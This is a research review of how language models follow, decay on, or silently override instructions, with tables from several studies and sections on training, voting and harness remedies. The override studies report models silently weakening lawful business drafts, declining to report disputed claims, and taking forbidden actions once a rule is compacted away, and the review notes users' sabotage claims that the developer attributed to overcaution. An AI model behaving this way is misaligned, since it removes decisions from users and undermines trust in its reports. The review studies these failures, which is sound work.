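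Reasoning also had opposite effects in the two studies. A prompt to reason first widened Llama 3.1 70B's gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points. When Claude Sonnet reasoned, it was faithful to only 10.3% of the conflicting documents and 42.4% of the agreeing ones. Its gap stayed at about 32 points because both rates fell. This shows a weakness of the measure, since a model that reported nothing faithfully would have a gap of zero. In its reasoning, Claude often argued that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it. GPT-4o more often discussed the structure of the summary without ever mentioning that the claim was changing, so someone reading its reasoning would have had no warning.

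### Silent changes to business documents

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested models on lawful, clear instructions for ordinary office work, such as drafting payment terms that had already been negotiated, writing a personnel policy or updating an internal programming interface. Each of 15 models received 145 prompts from 12 business areas once, for 2,175 runs in total. The paper counted a response as a silent override if it weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change.

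| Model | Silent overrides |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Average of all 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

These rates use all 145 prompts as the denominator. Counting only complete cases raises the Claude rates to 46.3% and 35.8%. The 11 models other than the two Claude models, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol averaged about 4.5%. The gap between the Claude models and the other 13 was especially wide in personnel work, where the two Claude models together made silent changes in 66.7% of cases and the others in 5.1%. The other models also made many silent changes in legal work, where the rates were 70.8% and 19.9%. Each of these Claude figures is based on only about two dozen runs, because each area had about 12 prompts.

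The other models' low rates show that the orders could be carried out. Deciding whether a draft has altered an order is harder. Suppose a manager asks for a clause requiring payment within ten days, and the model adds "unless the customer disputes the invoice in good faith". The addition weakens the clause, but many standard contracts contain similar words, and a reasonable reader could see it as competent drafting. The absolute rates therefore depend on how strict the judging is. In Young's tests of hints, changing the scoring method moved one model's result by 30 points. Strict judging alone would not explain why two models from one company have so much higher rates than the rest, though it could exaggerate the difference if Claude writes longer drafts with more qualifications.

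AlShikh also challenged Claude over four turns about 65 of its overrides. Claude admitted substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of these cases, and deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats in 20.0%. These admissions are weak evidence about the cause. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that a model's apology is not evidence of why it acted. A model can produce a plausible confession after reading its own altered draft and a complaint, even with no record of what led to the change.

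Camassa and Shiller found that models have limited ability to predict their own behavior. They asked each model to predict whether it would obey the instruction or follow the pattern, and the predictions were right 83.5% of the time. But always predicting the pattern would have been right about 73% of the time, because that is how often the models followed it. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would obey 14% of the time but obeyed 93% of the time.

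A model can also do poor work for reasons other than overriding a request. In November 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning research, as Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to overcaution and said that it does not degrade answers about AI research when the model is running. It had, however, limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Bad code caused by a missing skill reflects inability rather than an override, even if it looks the same to the user. Breunig recalls that Anthropic had planned safeguards for the earlier Fable 5 that would weaken some answers without telling the user, but backed down after criticism. Those changes would have come from the developer's controls, so asking the model for its reasons would have been even less useful.

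### Warranted departures and the separate fault of silence

A model is sometimes right to depart from an instruction. The user may have asked for something unlawful or dangerous to other people, or made an obvious mistake, such as dating a contract in the wrong century. The model may also know of a risk that the user has overlooked. In a summary, a false medical claim repeated without comment could mislead the next reader, who may never see the original.

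In both studies, a model can disagree and still pass. Zahraei and colleagues still count a summary as faithful if it reports the claim and disputes it in a separate note. AlShikh accepts suggested changes as long as the model keeps them clearly apart from the main draft.

A silent change takes the decision away from the user. If the draft contains the agreed payment terms and a note below suggests a longer deadline, the user can accept or ignore the suggestion. If the longer deadline is already in the draft, the user may send it to the other party without noticing. This is a problem even when the new deadline is better, because the user is answerable for terms they did not choose. An open refusal is less helpful than a good draft with a note, but it does not create this risk.

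When two instructions conflict, the model has to depart from at least one of them. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, found that models favour certain types of constraint regardless of which instruction has priority, much as they did in Vasileva's impossible prompts. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models often fail to mention the conflict. Prompting them to point out conflicts and ask for clarification worked, but they then also asked when there was no conflict. A rule that models must announce every departure could similarly lead them to announce departures they have not made.

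### Prohibitions in long conversations

Models can also become less likely to follow instructions as more text comes after them. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 12 models through a scripted session in which an agent investigates a fault in a web application. In the second turn, the agent reads a file with eight rules about form: three requirements, such as including a given incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as using no bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asks for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks the report against all eight rules.

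Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of the reports at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number in every report. Compliance with the rule against bullet points fell below 50% after about 11 turns in Mistral and 7 in Qwen 3.5 397B, though the confidence intervals are wide (5 to 17 turns for Mistral).

The evidence is narrower than the general law stated in the title. Four models have results for each separate rule, and three of them showed the difference between prohibitions and requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any length.

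Gamage tried to separate the type of rule from its difficulty by including easy and hard rules of both types. Gamage classes including the incident number as a hard requirement, but copying a fixed string is not obviously hard. In contrast, it is easy to slip into bullet points when writing a detailed report. Prohibitions are not always difficult, though, since models in Vasileva's test avoided a given word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint.

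The agent's own replies may also explain part of the difference. Each reply that begins with the required "STATUS:" gives the model an example to copy in the next one. A reply that avoids bullet points is a less visible example, and a single reply that uses them gives the model an example of breaking the rule. The same copying that overrides instructions in Camassa and Shiller's conversations would then help a model keep following requirements. Gamage did not test this, but one could by deleting the required markers from earlier replies.

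Gamage attributes the decay to attention, which has to cover more text as the session grows. In one arm of the experiment, the agent also received descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. Failures increased with the number of tokens, while the number of turns had a negligible effect of its own. However, length alone can't explain the failures, because the harm was much smaller when two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, received slightly longer descriptions of neutral tools. Gamage estimates that the content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect.

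### Rules that disappear from a summary

The model in Gamage's sessions could still read the rules, but long-running agents often lose the text that contains them. When an agent's history grows too long, the software that runs it replaces the older part with a short summary, a step called context compaction. The summary is meant to preserve the state of the task, so it can easily omit a rule from early in the session.

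*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures how often agents take a forbidden action after software compacts their history. In one of nine scenarios, a company's rule forbids sending email to outside addresses. The agent does other work for a while, the software compacts the history, and a user then asks the agent to email a contract to an external lawyer. A program, rather than a judge model, checks the address in the agent's email command. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent took the forbidden action, with 27 runs per figure.

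| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The middle column tests ability, and every model passed it completely. After compaction, an agent that breaks the rule usually does so because the rule is no longer in its context, not because the agent has overridden it. Three judge models labelled 81 compacted runs by whether the rule had survived. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not.

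An experiment with GLM-5.1 gives more direct evidence. The agent never broke the rule when given the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary that left it out, and in none once the researchers restored the rule to the same summary. The length of the history therefore does not explain these failures.

Chen suggests that a compacted rule can be worse than no rule, since DeepSeek broke the rules in 16 of 27 runs after compaction (59%) but in only 10 of 27 when it had never received them (37%). With so few runs, the difference could be chance. Across all seven models, violations were less common after compaction than without the rules, presumably because some summaries still included the rules.

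GLM-5.1's perfect score comes mostly from the summaries it writes. Chen had three models exchange summaries and gave each the five scenarios with company rules.

| Writer of the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rules in 53% of runs when given a summary by DeepSeek. Chen concludes that the summary causes the failure, not the agent, but the first row shows that the agent matters too. DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude when both were given summaries from the same writer. Each figure comes from only 15 runs.

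Compliance with arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, fell by an average of 50 points after compaction. Compliance with rules that match a model's safety training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, fell by only 6. A model that would refuse anyway does not need the rule in its text, so compaction does the most harm to rules the model can learn only from that text. Training helped models follow the instruction here, but in the summaries of disputed claims, their trained views led them to depart from it.

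Chen used very short summaries, which raised the violation rates. When the word limit on summaries rose from 15 to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Rules in the system message did not decay, because the software did not compact that message. The danger is therefore greatest for rules that a user gives during the session or that the agent reads from a file or its stored notes.

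### Instructions in delegated work

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer agents on longer errands across simulated versions of 35 services, such as Gmail and Slack. In one example, a user wants an agent to reply to an email from her husband and move the time of a family dinner. Standing instructions also require the agent to text him afterwards, close the related reminders and sign both messages "Love, Clara". The benchmark scores the outcome separately from whether the agent followed the instructions, and an attempt succeeds only if both are right.

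Twelve models each ran under five harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its history. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with the OpenHands harness, succeeded in 70.0% of attempts on average. In the tasks with added instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts achieved the required outcome but broke an instruction about how to do it. The most common violations were of instructions about what the response should contain and how to present it, when to ask questions or make assumptions, and what process to follow.

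The 30.6% is a share of failures, so if half of all attempts failed, about 15% of all attempts would have reached the right outcome in the wrong way. The figure would probably be lower for a random sample of errands, because annotators designed these tasks so that the added instructions would make a strong reference model fail.

Some of these violations are not overrides. An agent that books the right appointment but signs the message incorrectly could almost certainly have signed it correctly. But the typical task in *MultiVerse* takes about 17 tool calls, and an instruction to check a condition before each action may be hard to keep following over that many steps. Separating overrides from this difficulty would require giving the agent the same instruction in a much shorter task, which the benchmark does not do. Its outcome score shows how much checking only the final result would miss,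 since the dinner can be at the right time even if the husband never received the text message.

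## What reduces the failures

If an agent moves the dinner but doesn't send the text message, its developer could train it on errands with many instructions. The software around the agent could also give it one instruction at a time, run part of the work as ordinary code, or check the result before sending anything. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, mostly on simpler tasks than errands.

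### Imitation and reinforcement learning

A developer can train a model on combined tasks by having it imitate written solutions or by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the outcome, whereas the small network that learned to multiply with the help of an extra penalty needed a programmer to supply every carry. Most of the studies below use a version of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each question and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

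Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, asked models to combine the dates of historical events, for example to say which of two came first. They counted a question only if the model gave every fact consistently across several wordings and answered each sub-question correctly when asked separately. Three models recalled single facts about equally well (88% to 90%) but differed greatly on pairs of facts.

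| Model | Training | Pairs answered wrongly | Questions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | reinforcement learning on checked answers | 0% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning on human preferences | 12% | 25 |
| DeepHermes-3 | imitation of reasoning | 47% | 19 |

These percentages represent 0, 3 and 9 wrong answers. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 9, but it could easily explain the difference between 0 and 3. The pairs were also easy, with events more than 50 years apart, and the benchmark uses only 79 dated facts. On a small set of questions from mixed subjects, Qwen3-8B failed 21% of the pairs. Its advantage also disappeared on questions that combined about six facts, where every model failed at least two thirds of the time.

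The three models differ in much more than their training method, so a controlled comparison is better evidence. Yu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with the same training budget on the same questions, which combined two or four facts.

| Training | Failures with two facts | Failures with four facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% |
| Imitating answers only | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| Imitating reasoning and answers | 23.5% | 76.9% |
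| Reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 24.5% |

Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from better formatting, because the reward also covered the required format. Of the 251 failures the team read from all the models, 28% were scoring or formatting problems. At that rate, formatting could account for only about 20 of the 45 points gained on four facts.

The improvement was smaller on questions with more facts than those in training. Failures fell from 79% to 60% with six facts, but only from 81% to 74% with eight. A longer training run that included eight-fact questions reduced failures on them to 36%, while an equally long run without them left the rate at 72%. Turning on thinking mode helped about as much as this extra training. Qwen3-8B failed 19% to 29% of the questions with four to eight facts when thinking was on, compared with 57% to 92% when it was off.

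### Practising steps or whole tasks

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn single steps and then combine them without further training. In one task, the model updates a list. Inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting the item at position 0, which leaves [2, 4, 3], and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

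Training one copy of Qwen3-4B on single operations barely improved its performance on sequences, especially those that mixed insertions with deletions. Training another copy on sequences improved its performance on both sequences and single operations.

Their explanation is that a sequence puts the model in situations that single steps rarely cover. If ε is the error rate on single steps, they prove that

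probability of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε,

where C compares how often each situation arises in whole tasks with how often it appears in the single-step data. C is at least the number of steps. With ten steps, perfect coverage and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 10%. But if every whole task includes a situation that makes up only 1% of the single-step data, C is at least 100 and the bound guarantees nothing.

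The comparison may exaggerate the difference on the hardest task, where the model has to merge results from separate branches. Before any training, the model already got nearly all of that task's single operations right. GRPO trains the model on differences between attempts, so a group of attempts that all succeed provides no training signal, and the copy that practised single operations had little left to learn from.

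Practice on sequences also improved results on trees and networks with shapes unlike those in training, though the gains were smaller for lopsided trees and sparse networks. It helped only slightly when the task required a new skill, such as dividing points along two dimensions, or when a familiar problem was presented as a story about clinic appointments. Training models to imitate template solutions worked well at the trained sizes but much worse on larger problems, where reinforcement learning worked better.

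### Rewards for following constraints

Constraints suit reinforcement learning because a short program can compute the reward. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones. The training data contained none of IFBench's 58 types, so IFBench tests whether the model can follow kinds of constraint it wasn't trained on. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of answers.

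| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, by 19 points, though the model still failed more than half of the test. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though the test prompts have at most three. Reinforcement learning's advantage over preference training (DPO) is less certain. With the same prompts and starting model, it beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on IFBench. IFBench has 300 prompts, so chance could explain the smaller difference.

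AlpacaEval scores fell because a constraint checker does not test whether the response does the task. In one example, the trained model had to find the most profitable price at a flower shop while following rules about length, keywords and highlighting. It wrote the keywords in bold over and over instead of solving the problem.

Pyatkin and colleagues therefore added a reward model that scores general quality. If V is the reward for constraints and S the quality score, the total reward is

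- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0.

This restored most of the lost quality, and the paper describes the drop in instruction following as slight. On IFBench, however, the drop was about three quarters of the gain. The run lasted only 1,100 steps, so longer training might have kept more of the gain.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, trained models on much longer lists of constraints. Their reward is the share of constraints a response satisfies, so nine out of ten earns 0.9. This rewards a higher per-part rate, but a user who needs all ten cares about the all-parts rate. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B satisfied every constraint in 4.5% of the hardest tasks, and this rose to 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The scores are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 tasks, so chance could explain the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro,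 the best model they tested, scored 13.5%.

### Splitting the work and voting on each step

Asking fragile questions one at a time is a mild way of splitting up work. A more extreme way is to make a separate call to the model for every step, which also allows a program to correct errors by voting. Suppose three independent calls each get a step wrong 1% of the time, and the program takes the majority answer. At least two calls are wrong with probability

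3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. Over 100 steps, the chance of making no error rises from 37% to 97%. Voting on complete solutions would not achieve this. Each 100-step solution would be right only 37% of the time, so at least two out of three would be right only 30% of the time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used step-by-step voting on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length, contained the solution strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. The program kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same answer (the worst case), then over s steps

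probability of no errors = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle at an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly that of GPT-4.1 mini. Requiring a lead of three raises the chance to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and their system made every move correctly.

The formula assumes that repeated calls fail independently. When the team ran 10,000 of the steps twice, no step failed both times. With only about ten errors expected per run, this rules out strong dependence but not a few persistently difficult steps. The full run had some of these, including one that took 18 rounds. The program also discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so a program can use excessive length as a warning sign without having the right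 answer.

The same approach fails on a much shorter puzzle. Checker Jumping with 13 checkers on each side takes 195 moves, but *LEAD* reports that o4-mini gets a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If each call is wrong 60% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and more votes push this towards 100%. The usual mistake was to drop a checker while copying a long row of identical ones. Later calls receive only the new position and have nothing to compare it with, so the error is permanent.

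*LEAD* proposes giving the model slightly more context. The program first collects several single-move predictions from the model and accepts the move if they all agree. If they differ, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the program chooses the disputed move by a vote among these sequences. A model can often get a move right in the middle of a sequence even if it would get the same move wrong at the start. The table gives the share of puzzles solved.

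| Model and checkers per side | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved almost every puzzle with 16 checkers but none with 15, so the obstacle is particular positions rather than length. Lookahead uses about 7 million tokens per attempt for o4-mini with 13 checkers, compared with 1.5 million for voting. It also cannot correct a move when all the first predictions make the same mistake. Different models tend to fail on different moves, so combining votes from several models might help, but the paper does not test this.

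### Letting a program run the steps

A model that writes code can avoid voting on every step, because the computer carries out the steps exactly. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* tests whether the benefit comes from running the code or only from writing it. In its circuit task, a model must find the next part of a circuit from the parts found so far and 32 new examples. The model first has to cancel every known part's effect on the examples, so the work grows with depth.

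Two small Qwen3 models solved one such step with a code tool. The researchers then disabled the tool for the next step but left the successful program and its output in the conversation. The models could not carry out the program's method in writing. Their accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, about the level of guessing, and three rounds of revision did not help.

The harness can also keep the material outside the model's input. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which stores a long text as a variable in a program. The main model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends them to fresh copies of the model and combines the replies. For example, to count how many questions in a long list are about places, the main model can have the copies label small batches and then add up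 the labels.

After reinforcement learning on short tasks, this system also improved on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without the harness, the same model improved on the short tasks but much less on the long ones. Some strategies also carried over to new subjects, for example from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar maths problems.

The gains were smaller on eight harder benchmarks that did not share the structure of the training tasks. The training raised Qwen3.8-27B's average in the harness from 46.1 to 48.5, and the weaker Qwen3-30B's from 15.3 to 22.3. Without the harness, the untrained Qwen3-30B scored 22.6. Being able to write programs may therefore not help a model that writes them poorly.

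Training tailored to the benchmarks helped more. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark, devise a program that could solve it, and build artificial tasks that required the same program. Imitating solutions to these tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's average to 58.5, while reinforcement learning on the same tasks raised it to 52.9. This is the reverse of the result for historical dates and lists, perhaps because the solutions contained good plans that the model would rarely have tried on its own.

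The tailored model still had trouble combining tasks it could do. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If failures were independent, the model would complete about 90% of the chains (0.975⁴), but it completed only 55.2%, even with two attempts at each task. The 97.5% is probably inflated because the tasks were chosen for the model's success on them, though a true rate of 90% would still imply about 66%. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the model reduced the completion rate to 47.2%, while training the model to do so raised it to 77.5%.

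### Whether the program does the composing

In the million-step Tower of Hanoi, the program mostly combines the steps and the model only supplies them, since people wrote the strategy, the loop and the voting rule. In the recursive harness, the model determines how to divide the task and writes the program, although the tailored model learned plans that Opus had devised. Ordinary code then does the repetition, so a program learned on a short text can work on one 64 times longer.

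The experiment with the disabled tool suggests that the network often could not carry out the procedure alone. These systems put a symbolic machine next to the network, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the network would have to implement one.

Knowing which component did the composing helps predict errors, though a user who only wants a correct report may not care. A program does not correct a bad plan, as the kiwi problem showed. If the model divides a contract into pages and a definition on page 2 changes the meaning of page 40, each copy of the model may read its own page correctly, but the combined answer will still be wrong.

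### What a program can check

Guo and colleagues use rules to check word limits, paragraph counts and keywords, and a judge model to assess tone, style and persuasiveness. Programs can also check whether a puzzle move is legal or whether code passes its tests. They generally can't determine whether a summary preserves the meaning of its source, or whether a contract clause is weaker than the one a manager asked for. Most of the silent changes described in the previous section are changes in meaning like these.

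If a program can check a rule, the model doesn't always have to remember it. The program that scored Chen's agents could also have blocked their emails to outside addresses, even if the summary had left out the rule. Retries also depend on such a checker.

Scores are harder to trust for rules that need a judge. On the hardest tasks in *RECAST*, Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied all the judge-checked constraints 68.5% of the time and all the program-checked ones 20% of the time. This may be because counting words is harder than keeping a polite tone, but a lenient judge would produce the same gap.

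Judges are still useful in training. *VerIF* (2025) combined a program's checks with a judge's in the reward and reached 84.5% on IFEval. Without the program's checks the score was 76.2%, and without the judge's it was 74.7%. On CFBench, another test of constraints, removing the judge lowered the score from 72% to 59%, while removing the program made almost no difference.

Requiring a model to write its steps in a form that can be checked automatically can make its answers less accurate. A program could recompute every carry in a long multiplication if the model wrote the carries in a fixed format. But in preliminary experiments, He and colleagues found that requiring machine-readable intermediate results lowered the accuracy of the final answers, so they rewarded only the final answer.
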